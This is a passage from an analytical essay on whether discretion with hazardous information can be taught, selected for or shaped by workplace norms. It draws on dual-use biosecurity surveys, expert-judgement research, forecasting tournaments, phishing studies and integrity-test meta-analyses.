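None of these evaluations measured whether people who had taken a course made better decisions about what to disclose. Scientists reported their own decisions in the 2007 survey, but it did not connect their answers to any teaching. Of 1,744 respondents, 260 (15 percent) had made at least one change because of concerns about bioterrorism. The most common change, made by 156 respondents, was to limit conversations about their research. Seventy-two had avoided working with particular people, 69 had dropped an experiment and 24 had decided against submitting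 a manuscript.

These figures surprised most of the committee behind the survey. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 people had guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps. People who had acted on their concerns were probably more willing to reply, but even if nobody else among the 10,000 had acted, the share who had would be 2.6 percent.

A study of disclosure that looked only at publications would miss most of this. By 2008, the American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use concerns. Authors had modified four, and two others went unpublished because their authors would not provide full methods. By the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors may already have dropped the risky experiment or discussed it freely with many colleagues.

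Nobody checked whether the 260 scientists had made good decisions. The committee worried that some were overreacting, for example by breaking off collaborations and keeping foreigners out of their laboratories. Some respondents' comments support this concern, because they treated foreign students and researchers in general as a threat. Scientists who stop talking to colleagues because of their nationality share less information, but they are no better at judging which information is dangerous.

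It is not known whether dual-use courses encourage this, because the evaluations did not count the good disclosures that people had become afraid to make. The 2025 study gives some reason for concern. Students rated the projects as riskier than the experienced reviewers did (2.9 compared with 2.3 out of 5) and recommended more precautions for each (3.6 compared with 2.4 out of 8). If the reviewers were right, these students needed to become more selective, and a course that simply alarmed them would make their judgement worse.

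Much of the difference in risk ratings came from a project involving psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, and the reviewers may not have counted illegal drugs as a dual-use problem. The reviewers all came from North America or Europe, while the students came from almost every inhabited continent. Participants recommended managing communications about the project, one of the eight precautions, in 58 of 100 assessments. This comes close to a decision about disclosure, but they were advising on somebody else's work and had nothing to lose by being careful.

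False alarms would be a problem even for a good course, because seriously hazardous projects appear to be rare. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that people have kept discussing the same few experiments since 2003, despite a huge increase in American spending on biodefence. Suppose that ten of 1,000 projects are hazardous, and that before a course scientists recognise four of the ten and wrongly worry about 5 percent of the rest. Afterwards they recognise eight, but worry about 15 percent of the rest. They have improved by the usual measure of discrimination, but along with the four extra hazards they recognise, they raise 99 more false alarms.

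Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the course has taught participants to do when they are worried. Most universities could tolerate 99 unnecessary requests for advice from a safety committee. But if participants quietly drop the experiment or stop discussing it, nobody may ever find out that their concern was unfounded.

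## Whether infohazard judgement can be learned from experience

A scientist who drops an experiment because it might be dangerous rarely finds out whether it was. People usually improve their judgement by deciding many cases and finding out which ones they got wrong. If people who handle hazardous information seldom learn of their mistakes, twenty years of practice may make them more confident but no more accurate.

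### Why practice might not help

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the best-known account of when experience produces good judgement. The two psychologists expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is often flawed, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition is often excellent. They agree that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned. It develops only if the environment contains reliable cues and people can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but depends on such conditions.

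Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. They had seen many sick infants and had soon found out which ones were infected. Long-term political forecasters do not meet the conditions. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Kahneman and Klein describe, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

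People can learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked", and gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues but did not wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. According to the Learning Spy blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth's category also covers work in which feedback is absent or biased.

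Decisions about information hazards seem to meet neither condition. Serious harm is rare, may come years after a disclosure, and is hard to trace to one paper or conversation. Someone who withholds information doesn't see what harm or benefit sharing it would have caused.

Suppose a reviewer clears 50 papers a year for publication. One in 500 leads to serious harm, and investigators trace a fifth of those harms back to the paper. She will hear about a mistake roughly once every 50 years. A reckless colleague clears the same number of papers, but his are ten times as likely to lead to serious harm, so he contributes to about one such harm a year. After five years there is a 37 percent chance that he has heard of none of them, and he could easily take his clean record as proof of good judgement.

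Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is and not on how good it is. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Clear feedback did not reduce his misplaced confidence, so people who get no feedback can hardly be expected to correct themselves.

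### Where the argument is weaker

The claim about feedback is hard to dispute for the gravest decisions, because people can't learn from outcomes that are still unclear decades later. Bostrom and colleagues discuss two examples. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues and so started Britain's atomic bomb project. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, later worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Writing in 2016, Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps still too soon to say whether either disclosure had been a mistake.

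Smaller decisions can produce useful feedback. Rotblat correctly suspected that other scientists were doing similar experiments. A researcher who withholds a result can likewise watch whether another laboratory publishes it six months later, which would show that withholding it caused very little delay. The hospital staff who opened patients' files without permission got an email the same night.

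However, the quickest feedback may be misleading. The friend at dinner is pleased when the AI evaluator tells him about her method, and a scientist who publishes everything collects citations. Any harm comes much later, if at all. In a security office, the rewards may favour secrecy, because managers punish leaks but never hear about a treatment that wasn't developed because information was withheld. Experience could therefore make scientists more confident in sharing and security staff more confident in withholding. Researchers could check this by giving new and long-serving staff the same mix of good and bad requests.

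It is harder to say whether hazardous information has reliable warning signs, since too few disclosures have led to known disasters for anyone to compare them. But some parts of a decision about a hazard are easier to predict than others. A biologist may be able to judge whether a method works, whether it is already public and how many laboratories could copy it, but know very little about who would want to misuse it. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking the money owed to a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A biologist who is rightly confident about laboratory work may wrongly feel just as confident about who would misuse it.

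The argument also applies only to intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. It is a good reason for employers to distrust a veteran's gut feeling that a result is safe to share. But people can also reason through a case step by step, as sense-making training teaches researchers to do, and they can learn a method of reasoning by practising on problems whose answers soon become known.

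### Training forecasters

Political forecasting is a good test because it looks almost as hard to teach as judging information hazards. Between 2011 and 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which people estimated the probability of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes. The more effective version taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for traps such as overconfidence.

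Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5 on every yes-or-no question.

Among people working alone, untrained forecasters averaged 0.40 in the middle two weeks of a question's life in the first year, while those who had the more effective training averaged 0.36. In the second year the figures were 0.39 and 0.36. The second-year test statistics imply an effect size of about 0.3 for training. Teamwork had a larger effect, about 0.5. Training helped in both forecasting periods, which each lasted eight to ten months, whereas the benefits of a phishing lesson seem to fade within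 weeks or months. But the forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked, so the result does not show that a single lesson lasts that long.

Kahneman and Klein had called long-term political forecasting impossible, but the tournament's questions stayed open for only about 102 days on average. The two findings are compatible, and they suggest that people may still be able to improve at shorter-term questions within an unpredictable subject.

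Every forecaster also saw their own Brier score, and leader boards showed the best scores in each group. The lesson helped, but trained and untrained forecasters were all getting feedback, so comparing them does not show whether it would help people who never learn how their decisions turned out.

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested training to reduce errors in reasoning. In two experiments, people either played a computer game or watched a video about biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The games immediately reduced each bias by at least 32 percent and the videos by at least 19 percent. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24 percent for the games and 19 percent for the videos. The games, which included practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

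A scientist who badly wants to publish could benefit from a warning about confirmation bias, because she will easily think of reasons why her result is harmless. But even if she reasons without bias, she may lack the facts she needs to judge whether a terrorist could use her method.

### Supplying the missing feedback

A trainer could provide feedback where experience doesn't. One method is to have trainees judge past cases before they learn the outcomes. A trainee might read what was known when the discoverers of the supposed new botulinum toxin asked to withhold its genetic sequence, decide what she would have done, and then learn how the decision turned out. She could work through twenty such cases in a week, which may be more than she would meet in years of work.

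Judgement is hard to learn from outcomes because a good decision can turn out badly. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly how often such events occur, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

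A trainee who studied only that question would conclude that training makes people worse. The forecasters could learn otherwise because 199 questions closed over the two years. A trainer would struggle to find as many cases about information hazards, and famous cases are likely to be unusual. Published records of ordinary decisions are little help. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, three British research funders adopted reviews of possible misuse in 2005 and other bodies called for them, but little was made public about how such reviews worked.

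A more practical approach is to score people on smaller questions. Before deciding whether to release a method, a reviewer could write down the probability that another group will publish it within a year, that an outside laboratory will reproduce it, or that it will attract attention outside the field. She would learn the answers within months, and over a few years she could collect enough of them to see whether she is overconfident. This would improve some of the estimates behind such a decision, though it would not teach her how much harm a disclosure would do.

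Trainers could also try to learn from experienced staff. When researchers first asked the neonatal nurses how they recognised infections, the nurses couldn't explain. The researchers then went through particular incidents with them and identified a set of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. They confirmed these cues with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers. Interviews with people who have handled hazardous information for years might also produce useful cues. But the nurses had learned theirs by seeing which babies fell ill, while a veteran reviewer may have repeated the same mistake for decades without finding out.

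### How far expert reviewers agree

The fastest substitute for real outcomes is the judgement of an expert panel. A trainee could decide whether each of thirty invented results should be published and compare her answers with the panel's that afternoon. This works only if experts agree enough that her score depends on her judgement rather than on which experts were on the panel.

The evidence is discouraging. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found that experienced reviewers' risk ratings of iGEM projects varied no less than students' ratings did. Eight to 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project, and on some projects their ratings covered four of the five possible points. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

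The researchers also measured agreement about the eight possible precautions, which ranged from more training to stopping the work. For each pair of experts who had assessed the same project, they counted the precautions on which both said yes or both said no. On average, pairs agreed on 60 percent of the precautions.

Agreement of 60 percent is only slightly better than chance. The experts recommended about 2.4 of the eight precautions per project, or 30 percent. Two people who each said yes at random 30 percent of the time would both say yes 9 percent of the time and both say no 49 percent of the time, so they would agree 58 percent of the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by calculating how much of the possible agreement beyond chance people achieved, where 0 means none and 1 means all of it. Here the result is (60 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or about 0.05. Agreement was higher,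 at 81 percent, on whether to modify or stop a project, but mainly because few experts wanted to do either.

These figures probably understate how well reviewers agree in practice. The projects were borderline, since the researchers chose ones that raised some concern and iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work. The experts worked alone and couldn't question the students, and several said they lacked information. The researchers also counted "seriously consider" as a yes and "the team could consider it" as a no, which turns a small difference of opinion into a disagreement. Experts would presumably agree more about clear cases, such as a recipe for a lethal virus, but trainees need less help with those.

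A panel's average can be useful even when its members often disagree, because their individual errors partly cancel. If two reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.3, the averages of two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.8 by a standard formula, which is good enough to score a trainee. If the reviewers' ratings correlated at only 0.05, the panel averages would correlate at about 0.34, and a trainee could do well with one panel and badly with the other. An employer should therefore measure agreement among its experts before using them as a standard. It could also ask officials who classify government documents to judge the same cases, to see whether years of work under formal rules produce more consensus.

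Some of the disagreement may come from individual experts being inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein report that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In one study they cite, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula is consistent. A reviewer might similarly improve by scoring every case on the same few questions and always combining the answers in the same way. This would not correct a habit of giving too little weight to some danger.

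Experts could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Reviewers trained in the same laboratories could share a blind spot, and a course that scored people against those reviewers' judgements would pass it on.

### When one mistake is enough

A group may remain at considerable risk even if each member's judgement improves. When any one of several people can release a secret, it gets out if just one of them wrongly decides that it should be released. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

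Suppose ten people know about a dangerous result and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten keep it secret is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of a release is about 40 percent. Even a course that halved everyone's error rate would leave a 22 percent chance of release. To bring the group's risk down to 5 percent, the course would have to cut each person's error rate tenfold, to about 0.5 percent.

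Changing who decides can reduce the risk more than training does:

| Arrangement | Chance of a wrongful release |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten decides alone | 40% |
| Each decides alone after training halves the error rate | 22% |
| The group lets one of its members decide for everyone | 5% |
| Anyone may propose a release, but one independent reviewer with a 5% error rate must approve it | 2% |
| The same, but the reviewer wrongly approves half of the time | 20% |

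Letting one member decide works even if the group picks that person arbitrarily. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, letting the tallest person decide does almost as well as much more sophisticated strategies. A majority vote also does well in the model, and it protects the group against one member's bad judgement.

All these figures assume that people's errors are independent. If the ten people had all read the same misleading paper, they would tend to make the same mistake, and in the extreme case they would behave like one person with a 5 percent chance of releasing the result. Real colleagues probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make consultation less useful, because a reviewer with the same false belief will approve the release. The last row of the table shows that an easily persuaded reviewer helps little more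 than the training does.

Consultation can also go wrong in larger groups. American institutions covered by the dual-use policy had to review projects in groups of at least five. When eight experts assessed a student project on using insects to spread a protective virus among crops, two wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts shared that view, a random group of five would have a 24 percent chance of including none of them. Groups that agree from the start also tend to become more certain as they talk. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* therefore suggests that members think privately and then all state their views before discussion begins.

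Klein's "premortem" is another way to bring out doubts. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each person spends two minutes writing down why. A group deciding whether to publish could do this twice, imagining first that publication led to an attack and then that secrecy delayed a vaccine. If it imagined only the attack, it would produce only reasons to withhold.

A harder problem is that consulting people can itself spread the hazard. The teams in the forecasting tournament did well partly because they exchanged articles and explained their reasoning. But ten people who each hold a dangerous result may not know who the others are, and asking around could reveal the result. The evaluator can't ask her friend at dinner whether to tell him about her method without revealing that she has something to tell. She could ask a colleague who already knows. If she can't, Bostrom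 and colleagues suggest that she imagine a vote among everyone able to release the information and go ahead only if she thinks most would agree. People overestimate how many others share their views, so imagining a vote reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

Every arrangement that makes a harmful release less likely can also block a good one. If ten people each hold a useful result, at least one will almost certainly publish it, but if they all need approval from a reviewer who wrongly refuses a fifth of useful results, a fifth will stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their advice. Much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States,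 and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance more readily than failures, and that defiance may have done good mainly because past societies were too obedient. Neither reply is easy to test. The case for seeking approval is much stronger when the information is a method of making a pathogen more dangerous than when it is evidence that an employer has lied, because colleagues who share the employer's interests are poor judges of whether the public should know. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have told Ellsberg to go ahead.

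## The case that discretion is a stable trait

An employer whose staff share a dangerous secret could reduce the risk of a leak by choosing them more carefully. The argument for selection is that people have lasting differences in how they handle sensitive information, that these differences predict who will let something slip, and that training does little to change them. This is plausible, since most of us have one friend we would trust with a secret and another we wouldn't. But lasting differences could also come from people's jobs, and an employer who can't measure differences in character before hiring can make little use of them.

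### Repeat clicking at a university

The best evidence for lasting differences between people comes from phishing tests, because employers send the same people many fake emails over several years. Hydari and colleagues analysed the records of 19,341 faculty and staff at an American university that ran 17 phishing campaigns between June 2016 and February 2020. The average employee received about ten of the emails, and anyone who clicked saw a page of advice. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who had not.

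Some employees may be more likely to click on anything. Or clicking once and then seeing a friendly page of advice may have changed what people did next, perhaps by teaching them that clicking is harmless. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in three steps.

The researchers first compared people who received the same next email, so that a run of unusually convincing emails could not distort the result. They then adjusted for each person's recent record, because someone who has clicked a lot lately is more likely to click both now and later. They estimated how likely each person was to click from earlier clicks, earlier reports and the time since the last email, and gave more weight to people who did something unexpected, such as a usually careful employee who clicked. This weighting made the records of clickers and non-clickers similar, roughly as if chance had decided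 who clicked. Finally, they adjusted for lasting differences, using facts such as department, job status and whether the person had clicked on their first fake email.

| Adjustments, besides which email came next | Extra chance of clicking after an earlier click |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Recent record | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences | 1.4 points |
| Recent record and lasting differences | 7.1 points |

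Adjusting for both things leaves a larger effect than adjusting for lasting differences alone, possibly because the two models handle lasting differences differently. The model behind the 1.4 figure also gives each employee a personal tendency to click, which picks up lasting differences that the recorded facts miss. Standard software can't combine this feature with the weights, so the model behind the 7.1 figure leaves it out, and that figure may partly reflect lasting differences rather than the effect of an earlier click. Hydari and colleagues use 7.1 points as their main estimate but think the true effect lies between the two.

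They also write that lasting differences may explain roughly 85 to 90 percent of the apparent effect of an earlier click, but that figure relies on the lower estimate. If the effect is 7.1 points, the adjustments removed only 39 percent of the original 11.6. The study therefore shows that lasting differences matter, but not that they account for most repeat clicking.

A single click on a phishing email reveals little about a person. Four out of five people who clicked on one email didn't click on the next. Only about one in eight people clicked on a typical email, so roughly three quarters of the clicks on the next email came from people who hadn't clicked on the previous one. Dismissing everyone who clicks would also be impractical, because over half of the employees at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once in eight months.

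### Character or workload

The lasting differences between people in this study reflect their jobs as well as their characters. An administrator who opens invoices from strangers all day will probably click on more fake invoices than a mathematician who ignores most of her email, even if the administrator is the more careful person. As long as neither changes jobs, this difference will last for years and look like a difference in character. Department and job status capture some of this, but the models include them to remove lasting differences, not to explain them. Researchers could learn more by following people who move between busy and quiet jobs.

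A trait should also persist across situations, but the results here support the argument less well. Hydari and colleagues recorded which tactics each email used, such as urgency, authority or an offer of money. An earlier click raised the chance of another by about 11 points if the next email used the same tactics, but by only about 4 points if it used none of them. They conclude that people have several distinct weaknesses rather than one general susceptibility. For example, an employee who falls for an urgent request from the IT department may not fall for the offer of a free gift card.

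### Is an honest person honest everywhere?

Psychologists have argued about this kind of inconsistency for a century. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home and in games. The children's behaviour in one kind of test poorly predicted their behaviour in another, with correlations averaging a little over 0.2. A child who copied from an answer key might be honest about money. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel extended the criticism to personality in general, arguing that measures of traits rarely correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a given situation.

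Defenders of traits reply that one occasion is a bad measure of anybody. If people's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.2, then by the standard formula for averages, their average behaviour over nine occasions would correlate at about 0.7 with their average over another nine. People can therefore have quite stable characters even if their behaviour on a single day is a poor guide to them.

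I find this reply convincing as a defence of traits, but it helps some employers more than others.

Hiring people who are discreet on most days would help a hospital reduce gossip over the next ten years. It would be less reliable protection for a laboratory with one very dangerous result, because a single conversation could reveal the result, and a person's general character is a weak guide to how any one conversation will go.

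The situation can also matter far more than differences between people. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén) reviews an experiment in which 72 percent of people fell for a phishing email that seemed to come from someone they knew, compared with 16 percent when it seemed to come from a stranger. That 56-point gap is about five times the gap between recent clickers and everyone else at the university.

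Traits can still matter even when situations affect behavior. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, the psychologist Paul Sackett lists several ways to end up with $20 that belongs to someone else, including taking it from a friend's wallet, getting it from a cash machine and being given too much change by a shop assistant. More people would presumably keep the extra change than take money from the friend. But Sackett points out that in any one of these situations, some people will take the money and others won't, and an employer who can't change the situation may still want to know who will.

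### Personality tests and phishing

To select discreet people, an employer needs something it can measure in advance. The obvious candidate is the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientious people are careful and tend to follow rules, so we might expect them to protect information well.

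*How the big five psychological factors affect phishing* (Gordon and Russ-Eft, 2024) reviewed 16 studies. Six linked conscientiousness to better resistance to phishing, eight found no relationship and two found the opposite. The favourable results came mostly from studies that asked people to judge pictures of emails. When researchers sent people actual phishing emails, only one study found that any of the big five personality traits offered protection. Conscientious people may be better at spotting a fake when they are asked to look for one, but no better when they are working through their inbox.

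Counting studies in this way gives small and large ones equal weight, even though a small study can easily miss a real effect. But the correlations also tend to be small. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes an earlier study in which 58 people judged 50 emails. Correlations between personality and susceptibility ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, and even the largest would explain only about 3 percent of the differences in susceptibility. Personality was also only weakly related to how often people mistook honest emails for phishing, so it was a poor guide to who was overly cautious too. *Personality traits as predictors of vulnerability to persuasion* reports that traits only weakly predicted whether 651 people in Britain and the Gulf states said they would comply with manipulative requests.

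Sharing passwords is closer to disclosing a secret, but studies of it don't agree on which traits matter. According to *Security awareness of single sign-on account in the academic community*, some research links safe computer use to conscientiousness, while one study of risky habits, including password sharing, found that agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability mattered but conscientiousness did not. Newer findings on phishing also conflict with earlier ones. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026) reports that agreeable and extraverted people were better at recognising phishing, whereas the earlier studies that sent real emails tended to find them more susceptible.

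### Who keeps a secret

The Big Five may be too broad, and a narrower trait might predict discretion better. One candidate is self-concealment, the tendency to hide distressing or embarrassing personal information. Blomqvist, Csizmazia and Van der Hallen (2025), in *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy*, surveyed 220 people. Those who scored high on self-concealment kept more secrets and viewed secrecy more favorably, but did not rate themselves as better at keeping secrets.

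These were people's own secrets, and hiding an embarrassing fact about oneself is different from protecting an employer's information. Nobody checked whether people who thought they could keep a secret actually could. Still, the result gives employers reason to be wary of choosing secretive people in the hope that they will be discreet. People who like secrecy may withhold a great deal, including what their colleagues need to know.

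Friends and colleagues might be better judges than a questionnaire, since they decide every day whom to trust. *To Whom Do We Confide Our Secrets?* (Slepian and Kirby, 2018) reports five studies in which people confided more in compassionate and assertive people, and less in polite or enthusiastic ones. But people may choose a confidant because they want help, and the studies did not test whether compassionate people kept the secrets they heard. An employer who hired someone because others confide in them might therefore get a good listener who does not keep secrets.

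Whether people pass on a secret also depends on the secret. Pinker's newspaper column *There's a Secret to Keeping Secrets* describes research by Jessica Salerno and Michael Slepian in which people exposed about a third of the confidences they received, and were more likely to do so when they objected to the behaviour being concealed. Nguyen and Slepian, in a review of research on revealing secrets, likewise note that how immoral someone else's secret seems affects how likely people are to reveal it. The same person might therefore keep a colleague's illness secret for decades but expose his fraud within a week. A psychologist who only counted disclosures would consider her inconsistent, even though she may have excellent judgement.

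### Tests of integrity

Employers have much more experience testing for dishonesty than for indiscretion. Integrity tests are questionnaires designed to predict theft and other misconduct at work. According to Sackett, they grew out of the lie-detector industry in the 1960s and 1970s. Some ask directly about honesty, for example how common the applicant thinks theft is and how harshly employers should punish it. Others ask about traits such as impulsiveness and hostility. A third kind uses questions with a disguised purpose, such as why American cars have become more reliable. One of the answers offered is that manufacturers used to build them badly on purpose to sell more spare parts. The theory is that people inclined to misbehave tend to explain events in ways that would justify misbehaving.

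Applicants can fake the more obvious integrity tests when researchers tell them to, but the tests still predict misconduct among real applicants. Psychologists disagree about how well they work. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter standards to 104 studies and estimated 0.15. Studies by the companies that publish the tests averaged 0.27, and those by other researchers averaged 0.12.

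Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 for misconduct, which is closer to indiscretion than job performance is. The correlation was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 in employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Someone willing to admit to stealing on one questionnaire will probably admit to it on another, which inflates the highest figure. But supervisors and records miss most misconduct, which lowers the other two. The true correlation is probably in between.

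The original team disputed the lower estimates in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), objecting that the new analysis covered only some of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also argued that publishers might get better results for reasons other than bias. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied that only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards. Some of the excluded studies, which involved lie detectors, produced implausible correlations of up to 0.80.

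Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to explain why two meta-analyses of integrity tests disagreed, and could not. They thought that different standards for including studies were an unlikely explanation, and that neither team had documented its data well enough for anyone to find the real one. A later reanalysis by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimates the correlation between integrity test scores and job performance at 0.31, but with so much variation that it would be below 0.05 in about one setting in ten.

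Integrity tests would probably predict indiscretion less well than they predict misconduct in general. The 1993 analysis found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour as a whole better than theft alone, and leaking is an even narrower category. Many indiscreet people are honest. The AI evaluator who tells her friend about a new method over dinner isn't stealing from anyone, and may be trying to help.

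Sackett and colleagues' results suggest a better way to select people. The methods that best predicted job performance were mostly specific to the job, such as structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40), while the figure for general conscientiousness was only 0.21. An employer could therefore give candidates several realistic requests for information, some of which they should grant, and see how they respond. Such a test would measure what candidates can do now, whether their discretion is innate or learned. Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice, so an employer can select this way without assuming that discretion is fixed.

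### Can people change?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training can't alter lasting differences, since even personality changes to some extent. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. Most of the participants were receiving treatment such as psychotherapy, and emotional stability changed the most. An afternoon's course on confidentiality is unlikely to change anyone's character as much. But discretion also depends on knowledge and judgement, which courses in responsible research improve without changing personality.

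The phishing evidence supports the trait view more. Gordon and Russ-Eft cite a study by Canham and colleagues in which 6 percent of people fell for phishing habitually and did not respond to training. At the university, clicking once and then seeing advice seemed to make people slightly more likely to click again. However, everyone who clicked saw some advice, so Hydari and colleagues could not tell whether people would have done even worse without it.

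The kind of advice may matter too. After advice pages with none of the features the researchers recorded, an earlier click raised the chance of another by about 6 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points after pages that dealt with the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake, and close to zero after pages that also urged people to report suspicious emails. But with only 17 emails, it is hard to tell whether the pages or the emails caused the difference. Every email followed by a page about emotions also appealed to curiosity, and people who fell for such emails were less likely to click again anyway.

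### Vetting and the arithmetic of rare lapses

Governments already select people for discretion through security vetting. When American officials decide whether to grant someone access to secrets, they consider 13 subjects, including debts, drinking, foreign ties and how the person has handled protected information before. They are trying to predict both deliberate betrayal, such as a gambler with large debts selling secrets, and unreliability, such as a heavy drinker letting them slip. The same officials are interested in integrity tests, and Ones and her colleagues wrote an earlier version of their analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, for a US defence centre that studies personnel security.

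The accuracy of vetting is very hard to measure. Officials never find out whether the people they turned away would have leaked anything, and many leaks by the people they approved go undetected. A low rate of known leaks among approved staff could mean that vetting works, that few applicants were dangerous, or that staff are afraid of prison.

Even an accurate test would flag mostly discreet people, because serious lapses are rare. Suppose that 20 of an organisation's 1,000 staff are indiscreet, and that a test flags 70 percent of them but also 20 percent of the rest. It would flag 14 indiscreet people, miss six, and wrongly flag 196 discreet ones, so only one in 15 of the people flagged would be indiscreet.

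The National Research Council made a similar calculation in its 2003 report on lie detectors. If 10,000 employees included ten spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, even on generous assumptions about its accuracy.

The test in the example is also better than anything employers seem to have. Integrity tests predict misconduct with a correlation of about 0.3. If a test predicted the tendency to be indiscreet equally well and flagged 210 people, as in the example, it would identify about nine of the 20 indiscreet people. With a correlation of 0.15, it would identify six or seven. Choosing 210 people at random would identify about four. These estimates assume that the tendency follows a bell curve and that the 20 are the people in whom it is strongest.

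A weak test can still be worth using when an employer has many good applicants for a few sensitive posts. In the original example, 2 percent of all staff are indiscreet, compared with less than 0.8 percent of those who pass the test. If ten people chosen at random share a secret, the chance that at least one is indiscreet is 18 percent. If all ten have passed the test, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Most of the people turned away would have been discreet. This matters less if they can easily find other work than if they lose jobs they already have.

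The employer should also check what kind of people pass the test. If it judges the test only by how few of them leak, the candidates who look best will include some who never tell anyone anything, even colleagues who need to know.

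## The case that discretion comes from workplace norms

An employer that can't reliably pick discreet people may still get ordinary people to act discreetly. According to the norm account, most people handle sensitive information the way their colleagues do. If a hospital's staff gossip about patients in the lift, its new doctors will soon do the same, whoever they are.

The argument depends on three premises: conduct varies a great deal between workplaces, a person's conduct changes when her workplace or colleagues change, and the differences between workplaces are not due only to whom each one hires and keeps. The evidence for these premises is fairly good for fraud and police misconduct, but there is hardly any for the disclosure of secrets.

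### Four things people call culture

People who blame a leak on "culture" may mean any of four things. Each could change what the AI evaluator tells her friend at dinner without changing her character or her judgement:

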